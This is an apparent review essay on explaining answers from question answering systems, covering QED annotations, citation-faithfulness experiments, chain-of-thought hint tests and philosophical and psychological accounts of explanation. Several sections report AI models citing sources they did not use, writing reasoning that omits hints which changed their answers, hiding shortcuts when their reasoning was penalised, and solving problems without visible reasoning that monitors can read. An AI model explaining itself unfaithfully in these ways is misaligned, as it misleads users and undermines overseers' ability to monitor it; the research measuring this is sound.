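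Sometimes the sentence only implies the phrase that should match the question. One passage introduces the 11th season of *America's Got Talent* and then says that Grace VanderWaal "was announced as the winner". The annotator reads "the winner" as "the winner of America's Got Talent season 11" and links the added words to the question. Simple word matching would miss many of these links. In a sample of 100 referential equalities, the two phrases were identical in only 12, even ignoring capitalization.

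QED also separates two kinds of mistake. The answer "Diana Wynne Jones" requires a false referential equality between the film and the novel. If a system instead answers "Toshio Suzuki", the producer, the equality holds because the sentence about Suzuki is about the film, but producing a film does not entail writing it. Lamm and colleagues ran a user study on whether seeing these links helps people catch wrong answers.

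Like an expert system's trace, a QED explanation gives no reason to accept the rule it applies. This doesn't matter for "written and directed by", but a technical question might depend on a rule the reader doesn't know. QED also leaves the reader to check whether the passage is true.

### How much QED covers

Lamm and colleagues took their examples from Natural Questions, a Google dataset that pairs people's search questions with Wikipedia pages. They left out answers that came from tables. Three annotators worked through almost 9,000 examples, spending about two minutes on each, and judged that 10% had no valid short answer in the passage. The 77% coverage figure excludes that 10%. If they are included, QED could explain about 69% of the examples.

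The main obstacle was the single-sentence limit. In the passage about filming *And Then There Were None*, for instance, one sentence places the harbour scenes in Cornwall and another places the kitchen scenes in Hertfordshire. The Malfunkshun question from HotpotQA would fail for a different reason, because its answer depends on linking facts from two articles. Yes/no questions don't fit either, since the answer is not a phrase in the sentence. In the published version of the paper, Lamm and colleagues suggest extensions for all of these, such as a separate explanation for each item in a list of answers, but did not build them.

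The three annotators each sorted the same 100 examples into those with a QED explanation, those with a valid answer but no QED explanation, and those with no valid answer. Pairs of annotators agreed 73.9% of the time on average, ranging from 68% to 81%. One annotator was stricter than the others about the single-sentence rule. When two annotators both accepted an example, they mostly marked the same things, with an F1 agreement of 88.4 for finding the phrases and 84.1 for linking them. So the format seems fairly reliable where it applies, but people can disagree about which examples it applies to.

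### Training a model to answer and explain

Lamm and colleagues trained a model to find the answer and the referential equalities together, in passages known to contain an answer. For a question *q* and passage *c*, the probability of an answer *a* with an explanation *e* is:

p(*a*, *e* | *q*, *c*) = p₁(*a* | *q*, *c*) × p₂(*e* | *a*, *q*, *c*)

The first part chooses the answer and the second explains it. The two parts share some internal calculations, so training on explanations can still improve the answers. In the 2020 preprint, accuracy rose from 73.4% to 74.5%. The published 2021 version gives the starting figure as 73.0%.

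This gain is small, but so was the explanation data, with 5,154 examples against 91,632 for question answering. A much larger model, T5, improved only from 78.9% to 79.2%. T5 also became slightly worse at linking phrases when it learned both tasks, while the smaller model became better at it. The results are encouraging for QED as training data, but they are weak evidence that explaining answers generally makes models more accurate.

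### Reports on each stage of a system

Even when a system returns no answer to justify, the user may want to know what went wrong. *QA2Explanation* (Shekarpour, Nadgeri and Singh, 2020) describes a system called SINA that could give the population of Germany but not of Canada, because the Canadian figure was missing from its knowledge graph, a 2013 version of DBpedia. A user who did not know this would probably blame the program.

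QA2Explanation explains a pipeline in which several components process the question in turn. For the question "Did Tesla win a nobel prize in physics?", the first component should match "Tesla" to the knowledge graph's entry for Nikola Tesla and "nobel prize in physics" to the entry for that prize. The second should match "win" to the graph's "award" link. The third should build a formal query that checks whether an award link connects the two entries.

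For each component, a classifier uses features of the question, such as its length, question word and parts of speech, to predict one of three outcomes: success, no answer or wrong answer. The program then picks one of 11 handwritten templates and fills in the component's output. In the Tesla example, the classifiers predicted success for the first component and no answer for the other two. The user would therefore learn that the program had recognised Tesla and the prize but that the later components had returned no answer.

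These reports depend on classifiers' guesses, which were right 64% of the time for the first component, 60% for the second and 49% for the third. The classifiers even predict whether a component will return nothing, although the program could check this directly.

A report that every stage succeeded would also give the user no independent evidence that the answer is true, since the graph might be wrong. But a report can reveal that the system misunderstood the question. If a system returned "Diana Wynne Jones" and reported that it had matched "howl's moving castle" to the entry for the novel, a user who had asked about the film would see the mistake at once.

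Shekarpour and colleagues surveyed 80 people, who gave the system higher ratings for justification, education, involvement and acceptance when it displayed explanations. This is weak evidence because everyone saw the ten questions first without explanations and then with them, and the survey used cases where the classifiers had chosen the right templates. The survey also did not test whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones.

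A newer approach explains what each component of the system received and produced, using recorded data instead of guesses. In *Towards LLM-generated explanations for Component-based Knowledge Graph Question Answering Systems*, Schiese, Perevalov and Both (2025) used a framework in which every component requests its input with a formal query and stores its output as structured data. They turned these records into ordinary language with either templates or OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Three experts rated the results from 1 to 5. For explanations of the inputs, the templates scored 3.67 for correctness and the language models scored between 4.50 and 4.72. The two methods scored about the same for explanations of the outputs.

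The language models introduced errors of their own. In one case, the model presented an identification number as a confidence score and included an item that was not in the data. The records show each component's input and output, but not why a component containing a neural network produced that output from that input.

### What language-model products use instead

Products built on current language models mostly explain their answers with free text and citations, and some also show a chain of thought or a summary of one. They rarely display entailment trees or QED explanations. An explanation in any of these forms may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

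A citation serves roughly the same purpose as a supporting fact, but it is often less precise because it may point to a whole web page, whereas HotpotQA marks individual sentences. Free text has probably become the most common form because a language model can cheaply write a rationale for almost any question in seconds, without annotators or a single-sentence limit.

However, free text can skip the most important step. A model could reply that Diana Wynne Jones wrote *Howl's Moving Castle*, add a fluent sentence about her career and cite a reliable page about the novel. The explanation might be entirely true, but it would hide the false link between the film and the novel that a QED explanation has to show.

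## Does the explanation show how the system reached its answer?

Citations and written reasoning appear to show how a system reached its answer. Researchers usually test whether they do by changing something in the system's input and seeing what happens to the answer and the explanation. Many explanations fail these tests, but the failure rate depends heavily on the model and on how researchers count failures.

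### Correct citations and faithful citations

A citation is correct if the passage it points to supports the claim. It is faithful if the model also relied on that passage to make the claim. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a system that is asked to name the capital of Germany and retrieves two documents, one stating that Berlin is the capital and one praising its nightlife. If the model takes the answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is both correct and faithful.

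However, most language models can produce "Berlin" without any documents. A model might settle on that answer and then cite whichever document seems to match, which is called post-rationalisation. If it cites the first document, the citation is correct but unfaithful. If it cites the second because the word "Berlin" appears there, the citation is wrong as well as unfaithful, and a reader who opens the document will notice. But no reader can tell a faithful citation from a correct but unfaithful one, because the answer and the link are the same.

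Wallat and colleagues count a citation as faithful only if it meets three conditions:

1. The cited document is one that the system retrieved.
2. The document supports the statement.
3. The document had a causal effect on the statement.

Earlier evaluations of citations concentrated on the second condition. Some designs cannot meet the third. For example, a system may write its answer first and then run a separate search for supporting documents. Those citations may be accurate, but they cannot be faithful because the system had already written its answer when the search began. If the model sees the documents before it answers, its citations may or may not be faithful.

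One way to check is to edit the cited document. Suppose someone replaces "Hayao Miyazaki" with another name in the passage about *Howl's Moving Castle*. If the model still answers "Miyazaki" and cites the passage, it did not take its answer from that passage. Wallat and colleagues list this check but ran a different one. They reasoned that adding irrelevant text should not change which document a model cites, as long as its answer stays the same.

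### Planting words in the wrong document

They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. The questions came from Natural Questions, the Google dataset that Lamm and colleagues also used.

1. For each question, the system retrieved five short Wikipedia passages, and Command R+ wrote an answer with citations attached to particular phrases. When the question was about the biggest penguin in the world, for instance, it cited a document for the phrase "Emperor Penguin".
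2. The researchers copied a cited phrase, usually only two to four tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and added it to the end of a different document.
3. Command R+ answered the question again, with the altered document among its sources.
4. The researchers checked whether it now cited the altered document for that phrase.

The words "Emperor Penguin" at the end of an unrelated page are not evidence about the size of penguins. If the model cites the page because of them, it is matching words rather than using the page's content.

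When the altered document was random, Command R+ cited it in 12% of cases (116 of 936). The rate was 55% for documents it had already cited for another phrase, and 57% for documents it had rated as relevant but not cited.

Wallat and colleagues found that models cited up to 57% of the altered documents. They overstate this result when they conclude that models post-rationalise up to 57% of their citations, because they did not measure how often citations are unfaithful in normal use. Command R+ may well have relied on the original document before the others were altered. The test can also miss unfaithful citations, because a model that produces "Berlin" from its parameters and then reliably attaches the best-matching document would always pass.

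### Why a second study found a much lower rate

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment in September with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model about a fifteenth the size of Command R+. They told it to answer from five passages and to end every sentence with exactly one citation. Then they took a sentence from the answer and copied the four consecutive words with the most letters into a passage that the sentence had not cited.

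In one case the question was who plays the Joker in the film *The Dark Knight*. The model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of an unrelated Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

They also added a control. A model might cite the altered passage for reasons unrelated to the planted words, so they subtracted the rate at which it cited the same passage without them:

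attributable rate = citation rate with the planted words − citation rate without them

The second rate must be zero for passages that the model had retrieved but not cited, because removing the planted words restores the original input, and the model did not cite the passage when given that input.

| Questions | Source of the passages | Citations that moved | Attributable rate |
|---|---|---|---|
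| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 52 of 371 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 29 of 319 | 9.1% |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 64 of 433 | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth | Other web pages | 25 of 864 | 2.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan describe the rate on the Wikipedia-based questions as roughly one in seven, but the three rows total 145 of 1,123, which is closer to one in eight. They do not know why the rate was so much lower for RAGTruth, where the passages came from a different kind of source and the answers were longer.

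The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. Because Khan and Bhuyan chose passages it was already citing, the model cited all of them somewhere in the answer without the planted words. It cited 79% to 90% with the planted words, so that high rate doesn't show that the words attracted citations. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations for the sentence they had copied from, the attributable rate was 11% to 20%.

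The control does not explain the gap between 57% and 14%, because it is zero for the kind of document that produced both figures. Wallat and colleagues also left out cases in which the original phrase did not reappear in the new answer, while Khan and Bhuyan kept all cases, but this difference could explain at most part of the gap. The phrase reappeared in 63% to 70% of cases, so even if Command R+ had never cited the altered document in the other cases, its overall rate would have been at least 36%.

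The citation format probably matters more. Command R+ could cite several documents for one phrase, so it could add the altered document and keep the original. Qwen could cite only one passage per sentence, so its citation counted as moved only if it dropped the right passage. The planted words also differed. For Command R+, they were the exact phrases it was citing a source for, which were often names, whereas for Qwen they were four long words from the middle of a sentence, which may not include the answer.

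The models differ in procedure as well as size. Command R+ predicts which documents are relevant and which it should cite before it writes its answer. That step may screen out random documents but let through a relevant one that contains the right words. The two studies report similar figures for random documents, 12% for Command R+ and 10.8% for Qwen on Natural Questions, so the gap seems to arise mainly with documents that look relevant. Nobody has yet tested these differences one at a time, and neither figure is a general rate of unfaithful AI citations.

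Both results also have an innocent interpretation. Qwen was told to use only the passages, and the cartoon summary did contain words from the answer after the planting. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing the summary might count as following instructions, but they did not check a sample by hand to see how often this interpretation fits. It doesn't fit the Joker case very well, since "Heath Ledger plays the" stops before naming a role.

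### Training on correct answers

Developers increasingly train question answering models by rewarding them when their final answer matches a reference answer. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained this way from the same Qwen model. On Natural Questions, the agents' citations moved at rates of 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7%, compared with 14.0% for the original Qwen model. No agent did significantly better than the original on any of the four question sets, and R-Search did slightly worse on RAGTruth, at 5.9% against 2.9%.

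This isn't surprising, because an agent that finds the right answer gets the same reward whether it cites the right passage or the wrong one. Khan and Bhuyan suggest using their test during training and penalising a model whose citation follows the planted words.

Their study was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller improvement. It also gave the agents fixed passages, although they were trained to run their own searches. One agent, Search-R1, replied "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. The agents might cite more faithfully when they choose their own documents.

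### Does written reasoning mention what changed the answer?

A chain of thought may be more faithful than an explanation that a model writes after answering. A language model generates each word based on the words before it, so written reasoning can influence the answer only if it comes before the answer. Even then, the reasoning can leave out factors that affected the answer.

Researchers mostly check for such omissions with the hint test. A multiple-choice version of the film question could list Miyazaki as option B and Jones as option C.

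1. The model answers the question and chooses B.
2. The researchers ask again, adding a hint such as "A Stanford professor who is an expert in film believes the answer is C."
3. If the model now chooses C, they count the hint as having influenced it.
4. They check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. If it argues that Jones invented the story and so must be its writer, without mentioning the professor, it fails.

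The test gives a rate for each model:

acknowledgement rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced answers

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to 2023. That year, Turpin and colleagues biased models' answers with authority figures and patterns in the position of the right option, and found that the models' written reasoning did not mention these influences. In 2025, Chen and colleagues gave six kinds of hint to models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

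Young then ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, using 498 questions on academic subjects. All the hints pointed to wrong answers. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times across the five kinds of hint that added text to the question, and they acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

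Young found almost no relationship between a model's rate and either its size or the length of its reasoning, so a long chain of thought is not good evidence of candour. OLMo-3-7B-Think wrote the most and ranked tenth of the 12 models, while GPT-OSS-120B wrote almost the least and ranked second.

The results depended heavily on the kind of hint and on the method of deciding what counts as an acknowledgement. Young mainly used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method searched for telltale words such as "professor", then passed unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

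| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

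The biggest disagreement is over the professor. The reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 often judged that the argument did not depend on the professor's opinion. A chain of thought might note what the professor believes and then argue for the same answer on other grounds. That account is honest only if the other grounds would have been enough without the professor, and they evidently weren't, because the model had chosen a different answer before it saw the professor's opinion.

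Young's results show that the ranking of the models changes with the method, although Young writes that it stays stable. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh according to Claude Sonnet 4 and first according to the other method, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think drops from third to ninth. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost double the 39% that Chen and colleagues reported. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

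Another of Young's comparisons may matter more to people who use question answering products. Words related to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only about 28.6% of the final answers. GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning contained them 93% of the time, and its final answers never did. A user who sees only the answer and its short explanation would therefore usually not learn about the hint, even when the model had written about it at length.

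### Why another study found that models rarely mention hints

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) reports a much lower figure from tests of 11 models in December 2025. The models' reasoning mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. Excluding one model with very few trials, the rate ranged from 2% for GPT-5.2 to about half for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Mehta counted every trial, including those in which the model ignored the hint and chose the right answer. The hint did not influence the answer in those trials, so there was nothing to disclose. The figure therefore can't be compared with Young's or treated as a rate of unfaithfulness.

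Mehta then asked the models whether they had noticed any hints, and they answered yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta takes this to mean that they had seen the hints and chosen not to report them. That doesn't follow, because the models could still read the question and may have found the hints only when asked about them.

The models also tend to report hints whether or not there are any. When Mehta told them to look for hints before answering, they reported one in every trial that contained a hint and in 68.2% of trials that did not. The instruction also reduced their accuracy by about 16 percentage points. So telling a model to disclose everything that might influence it is not a reliable way to get a faithful explanation.

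### Unfaithful, or only incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that researchers have read too much into the hint test. A model's answer results from a vast number of parallel calculations, and a few paragraphs of prose have to leave most of them out, so reasoning that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false. They say the test usefully measures whether a model reports a particular influence, but not whether its reasoning reflects how it reached the answer.

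They first reproduced the usual result. In three small models, the reasoning behind switched answers did not mention the hint at least 80% of the time. They then applied other tests of faithfulness to those cases.

One test replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots. If this changes the answer, the reasoning contributed to it and counts as faithful. By this standard, more than 20% of the failures were faithful in many of the settings tested, and 60% were in one setting. Another test alters the model's parameters so that it "unlearns" a single step of the reasoning, and checks whether the answer changes. For one model, Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the failures that could be tested this way contained a step that affected the answer.

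Zaman and Srivastava also asked whether a model that leaves out the hint once would mention it on another try. They generated 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* responses would mention the hint. If *n* responses switched to the hinted answer and *c* of those mentioned the hint, the estimate is

faithful@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* responses out of *n*. For the professor hint, one model, Gemma-3-4B, reached almost 90% with 16 tries. The other two stayed below 50%. For hints in the question's data or in the formatting of the options, extra tries made little difference.

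This evidence is weaker than it looks. If a model mentioned the hint in only 13% of its responses to each question, it would still mention it at least once in 16 tries on about 89% of questions. Users normally see only one response. Zaman and Srivastava answer that if mentions were random, extra tries should help with every kind of hint. But if a model almost never mentions a particular hint, 16 tries will barely help, so the flat results could reflect a very low starting rate.

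Their best evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. It can act directly, or it can change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. They took cases in which the reasoning never mentioned the hint and mixed the pieces, measuring each time the probability *p* that the model gave to the hinted answer:

direct effect = *p*(question with hint, original reasoning) − *p*(plain question, original reasoning)

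indirect effect = *p*(plain question, reasoning written after the hint) − *p*(plain question, original reasoning)

The indirect effect is measured by removing the professor from the question but keeping the reasoning the model wrote after reading about the professor. If that reasoning makes the hinted answer more likely by itself, it contributes to the model's answer. In the three small models, the indirect effect of the professor hint was reliably above zero on every set of questions, and it was often about as large as the direct effect. The results were less consistent in Qwen-3-32B, a larger reasoning model. When the hint was in the question's data, the reasoning that followed it made the hinted answer less likely.

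So reasoning that omits the hint often affects the answer, but that does not make it an adequate explanation. In the film question, the professor's opinion favouring Jones leads the model to argue that Jones is the writer because Jones invented the story, and this argument leads it to choose C. Because the argument affects the answer, it meets the condition that Lamm and colleagues set for a faithful explanation. It fails the standard of Schuff and colleagues because the professor's opinion is a silent fact, meaning that the model used it without displaying it. Both sides could accept all the experimental results and still disagree about whether to call this reasoning faithful.

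The indirect effect and the test with three dots each check whether the argument affected the answer. The hint test checks whether something else influenced it, but detects only influences that researchers thought to add. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all written reasoning is faithful, and they recommend reporting several measures together.

A weak point of their own study is the language model they used to detect whether the reasoning mentioned a hint. Only 36% of the cases it flagged were real mentions, and it found only 31% of all real mentions. They repeated two of the tests using only reasoning that contained none of the hint's wording, and their conclusions held.

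Measures meant to test the same thing can also give conflicting results. In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024) studied explanations that models write after answering. They scored the explanations by how closely the pattern of internal states that drove them matched the pattern that drove the answers. On a set of common-sense questions, Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model scored 39 out of 100 and the 27-billion-parameter version scored 37. An older method, which instead compares the influence of the words in the question, gave the same models 89 and 15.

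A model's written reasoning can also change for reasons that have little to do with what the model does. When developers penalised the written reasoning in a small training run, the share of the model's shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Models can also solve increasingly hard problems with no visible reasoning. GPT-6 Astra did so on maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models did so on problems that would take the student about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

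### When a sound justification is enough

For someone who only wants to know who wrote a film, a sound justification is enough, even if the model produced it after the answer. We accept mathematical proofs on the same terms, because a mathematician can check a proof line by line without knowing how its author thought of it.

For this to work, the explanation must establish the answer by itself, and the reader must be able to check it and must do so. Checking gives the reader some protection even against hidden influences. In Young's test the hinted answer was always wrong, so any argument for it had to contain a false premise or a bad step. Someone who knew the subject could find the mistake without knowing about the professor. But many of the questions were graduate-level science, and most people who need help with such a question could not check the argument.

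Wallat and colleagues say that documents in law and medicine are often so complicated that a reader may struggle to tell whether they support the answer, which makes it more important to know whether the model really used them. They have a point, but a faithful citation would solve only part of the problem, because a model can rely on a document and still misread it.

A sound justification can also mislead when the evidence is mixed. Suppose a patient asks which of two drugs works better and mentions that a friend strongly recommends the first. The system recommends the first drug and correctly cites a well-run trial in which it did better. But two larger trials favoured the second drug, and the model would have recommended that one if the patient hadn't mentioned the friend. A faithful explanation would show that the friend's opinion influenced the answer, but a fair summary of all three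 trials would protect the patient at least as well, even though it would show nothing about how the model works.

That summary is not enough for the people responsible for the system. They need to know whether a friend's opinion will also sway the answer to the next patient, and the trials don't show this.

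## What do philosophy and social science say about how people explain?

Philosophers disagree about whether an explanation can be good in itself or only good for someone. Question answering raises the same issue, since an explanation that satisfies a film fan can be useless to the engineer who maintains the system. Psychologists have run experiments on which explanations people give and prefer, and some AI researchers want systems to follow the same patterns.

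### Deriving a fact from laws

*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) gives the classic account of explanation that leaves out the audience. On this account, we explain an event by deducing it from general laws and the conditions at the time. For example, when someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, the mercury drops briefly and then rises. The conditions include the hot water and the glass tube partly filled with mercury. The laws are that glass and mercury expand as they warm, that mercury expands much more, and that glass conducts heat slowly. The glass therefore expands first, which gives the mercury more room, and then the mercury warms up and rises.

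Schematically, the explanation is a deduction:

> C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ (the conditions)
>
> L₁, L₂, …, Lᵣ (the general laws)
>
> Therefore, E (a description of the event)

Hempel and Oppenheim set four requirements:

1. E must follow logically from the conditions and laws.
2. The deduction must need at least one general law.
3. The conditions and laws must be open to test by observation or experiment.
4. The conditions and laws must be true.

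They considered replacing the last requirement with a weaker one, that the available evidence should strongly support the conditions and laws. But then an explanation could be correct at first and stop being correct when new evidence came in. They thought it more sensible to say that such an explanation had never been correct.

According to Hempel and Oppenheim, a complete explanation of an event could have been used to predict it, if someone had worked it out in time. Most everyday explanations do not meet this standard, so Hempel and Oppenheim call them incomplete. For example, a car may have overturned because a tyre blew out, but knowing about the blowout alone would not have let anyone predict the accident.

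A QED explanation has a similar structure, since it deduces the answer from the passage and a rule. However, the rule comes from the meaning of the words, not a law of nature. The deduction also shows that Miyazaki wrote the film without explaining why he did. A complete explanation of why would need precise laws of human behaviour. In discussing a crash in cotton prices, Hempel and Oppenheim conceded that nobody could yet state such laws.

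### Answering someone's question

The deductive account has trouble distinguishing what explains from what is explained. *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation* (van Fraassen, 1980) illustrates this with a story about a tower and its shadow. Given the tower's height, the position of the sun and the fact that light travels in straight lines, we can use trigonometry to deduce the length of the shadow. But we can deduce the tower's height from the length of its shadow in the same way, and we would not normally say that the shadow explains the height.

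That night a maid gives the guest another account. The host had murdered a woman he loved, and built the tower so that its shadow would cover the terrace where he had first declared his love. If she is right, the shadow helps explain the tower's height, although the trigonometry is the same.

Van Fraassen concludes that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that the context determines which question someone is asking. Formally, a why-question is a triple:

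Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩

- P is the topic, the fact that the person asks about.
- X is the contrast class, which contains P and the alternatives to it.
- R is the relevance relation, which determines what kind of reason the person wants.

An answer to a why-question has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A", where P is the fact to be explained, X is the set containing P and its alternatives, and A is the reason. The answer implies that P and A are true, that the alternatives are false, and that A is the kind of reason the person asked for. If someone asks why blood circulates, "because the heart pumps it" and "to bring oxygen to the tissues" are both possible answers, depending on the kind of reason they asked for.

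The same words can express different questions. For example, "Why did the system return Miyazaki?" may be a request for evidence supporting the answer or for the process that produced it.

Critics object that van Fraassen puts no limits on R, so almost anything could explain anything if someone wanted that kind of reason. He does offer three criteria for judging an answer: how likely A is to be true, how strongly it favours P over the alternatives, and whether another answer makes it irrelevant. In his example of the last, a university admitted a smaller share of women than of men, so when it rejected Janet, her sex seems to explain why. But each department admitted men and women at about the same rate, and women tended to apply to the departments that rejected a larger share of applicants. Once we know that Janet applied to study history, her sex no longer helps explain why she was rejected.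 Van Fraassen admits that he has no formula for combining the three criteria.

### Trying to make someone understand

In *The Nature of Explanation*, Achinstein starts from the act of explaining and treats the explanation as its product. In *The Pragmatic Character of Explanation*, Achinstein contrasts this kind of view with models such as Hempel's, which seem to leave context out, but warns that critics and defenders of those models may mean different things by "pragmatic".

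Sovrano and Vitali (2021), in *Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering*, quote Achinstein's definition of explaining and apply it to software. Roughly, a speaker explains something by saying words intended to make it understandable by letting the listener know that they correctly answer a question. So a person can answer a question without explaining anything. Sovrano and Vitali's example is replying "I am fine" to "How are you doing?". The reply becomes more like an explanation if the speaker adds that a worrying medical test has come back negative.

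This definition is awkward for question answering systems, because it is unclear whether a program can intend anyone to understand. Sovrano and Vitali replace the intention with a task they can program, which is to anticipate questions the person has not asked, such as what something is for or how it works. A lecturer does much the same when giving an overview before the students know enough to ask.

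Sovrano and Vitali tested the idea on more than 60 people, who used explanations of two AI systems, one that approves credit and one that predicts heart disease. One version displayed all the information at once. A second was interactive but answered only "how" and "why" questions. The third anticipated many more questions and also let people ask their own. They report that covering more questions made the explanations significantly more effective. But the third version differed from the second in two ways, and either could have produced its advantage.

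### What psychologists have found

Philosophers mostly argued from examples like the tower and its shadow, while psychologists have tested how people explain things. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science for AI researchers. Miller thought most of these researchers relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. In an earlier paper, Miller and colleagues found that a small sample of work on explainable AI rarely cited social science, and they warned against letting AI experts judge what lay people need.

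Miller's main findings from the survey were that people explain things by contrasting them with an alternative, mention only a few of the causes, prefer causes to statistics, and adapt their explanations to the listener.

### Why this rather than that?

People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. Miller calls this the foil, a term from the philosopher Peter Lipton (not the Lipton who wrote about interpretability). Suppose Elizabeth opens a door and someone asks why. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either. According to Peter Lipton, an explanation should cite something that caused the event and has no counterpart in the history of the foil.

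To answer "Why Miyazaki rather than Jones?", a system only has to explain that the question is about the film and Jones wrote the novel. To answer "Why Miyazaki rather than Suzuki?", it has to explain that Miyazaki wrote the film and Suzuki produced it. The distinction between the film and the novel doesn't answer this second question, because both men worked on the film. A system that only highlights the sentence about Miyazaki leaves readers who ask either question to work out the difference themselves.

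Contrast also makes explanations shorter. Miller imagines a program that identifies spiders, beetles and other arthropods from pictures. A full account of why it labelled a picture "beetle" would cover the legs, eyes, wings and lack of a stinger. An explanation of why it chose "beetle" rather than "spider" only needs to mention that the animal has six legs, not eight.

Experiments suggest that people explain by contrast without being told to. In a study by Chin-Parker and Cantelon, some participants described robots and others explained why each robot belonged to its category. Those who described the robots mentioned more features overall, while those who explained concentrated on the features that distinguished the categories.

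People often leave the foil unstated. Miller suggests asking the person for it, or assuming that they are comparing what happened with what normally happens. A reading model already scores every candidate answer, so a question answering system could instead contrast its answer with the runner-up. But the runner-up might be Suzuki when the person is thinking of Jones, and then the explanation would be true but would not answer the person's question.

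Philosophers also disagree about whether every why-question has a foil. Van Bouwel and Weber argued that merely curious people may want the whole chain of causes, and that contrasts arise mainly when something is surprising. *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions* argues that, properly understood, "Why P?" and "Why P rather than Q?" can be read in equivalent ways. A designer probably doesn't need to settle this dispute, because a short remark about the novel gives someone thinking of Jones what they need, and anyone with no alternative in mind can skip it.

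### Which causes do people mention?

Even with a foil, an event usually has far more causes than anyone wants in an explanation. Kahneman and Tversky wrote a story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car crash, and when the psychologist Denis Hilton later diagrammed it, he included over 20 events and 30 causes. People seem to choose among causes in fairly predictable ways.

When people explain an event, they look for what was abnormal. In one study, participants read a story about a crash in which the victim either took an unusual route home or took his normal route but left a little early. They imagined that they belonged to his family and completed a sentence beginning "if only". Those who had read about the unusual route were more likely to wish that he had taken another one, and those who had read about the early departure were more likely to wish that he had left at another time. The choice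 of cause also depends on whose point of view people take. When participants took the side of the teenager who had hit the victim while driving on drugs, they more often imagined changing something the teenager had done.

Abnormality also explains why "because of faulty seals" is a better explanation of the 1986 *Challenger* explosion than "because there was oxygen in the atmosphere". Both were necessary for the explosion, but oxygen is present at every shuttle launch. In the film question, the unusual circumstance is that two works share a title, so a system should mention that before anything true of films in general.

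People also favour causes that someone could have controlled. Girotto and colleagues wrote a story about a man who comes home late and finds his wife unconscious, and she later dies. Four things had delayed him, including heavy traffic and his own decision to stop at a bar. When participants had to undo one of them, they overwhelmingly chose the stop at the bar, wherever it came in the story. They were less inclined to undo a stop he was forced to make, for example by an asthma attack.

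Intention also affects how people judge explanations. Hilton and colleagues described an accident caused by ice on a road, and varied how the water had got there. Participants rated the water's source as the best explanation when someone had sprayed the road on purpose, lower when someone had spilled water accidentally, and lowest when the water came from a storm.

These findings apply most directly when the user asks why an event happened. If someone asks why the *Challenger* exploded, the answer is an explanation, and "faulty seals" is the kind people expect. The preference for controllable causes may also help a system explain its mistakes. If it wrongly returns "Jones", telling the user that adding the word "film" might help is more useful than describing the model's parameters, because the user can change the question but not the parameters.

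### Causes and probabilities

Miller also reports that people are rarely satisfied when someone explains an event with a statistic. If a student asks why she got 50% on an exam, telling her that most students got about 50% doesn't help much. It helps more to say why most of them did, and most of all to say what was wrong with her own answers. Miller summarises this finding as "Probabilities probably don't matter", but accepts that truth and likelihood are important.

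People do not always prefer the most probable explanation. Read and Marcus-Newhall told participants about a woman who had gained weight, felt tired and was nauseous. Participants preferred the explanation that she was pregnant to the explanation that she had stopped exercising and caught both mononucleosis and a stomach virus. That is reasonable, since three separate causes at once are less likely than one pregnancy. Lombrozo later ran a similar experiment with diseases and told some participants how common each disease was. They still tended to choose the single cause unless the combination was considerably more likely.

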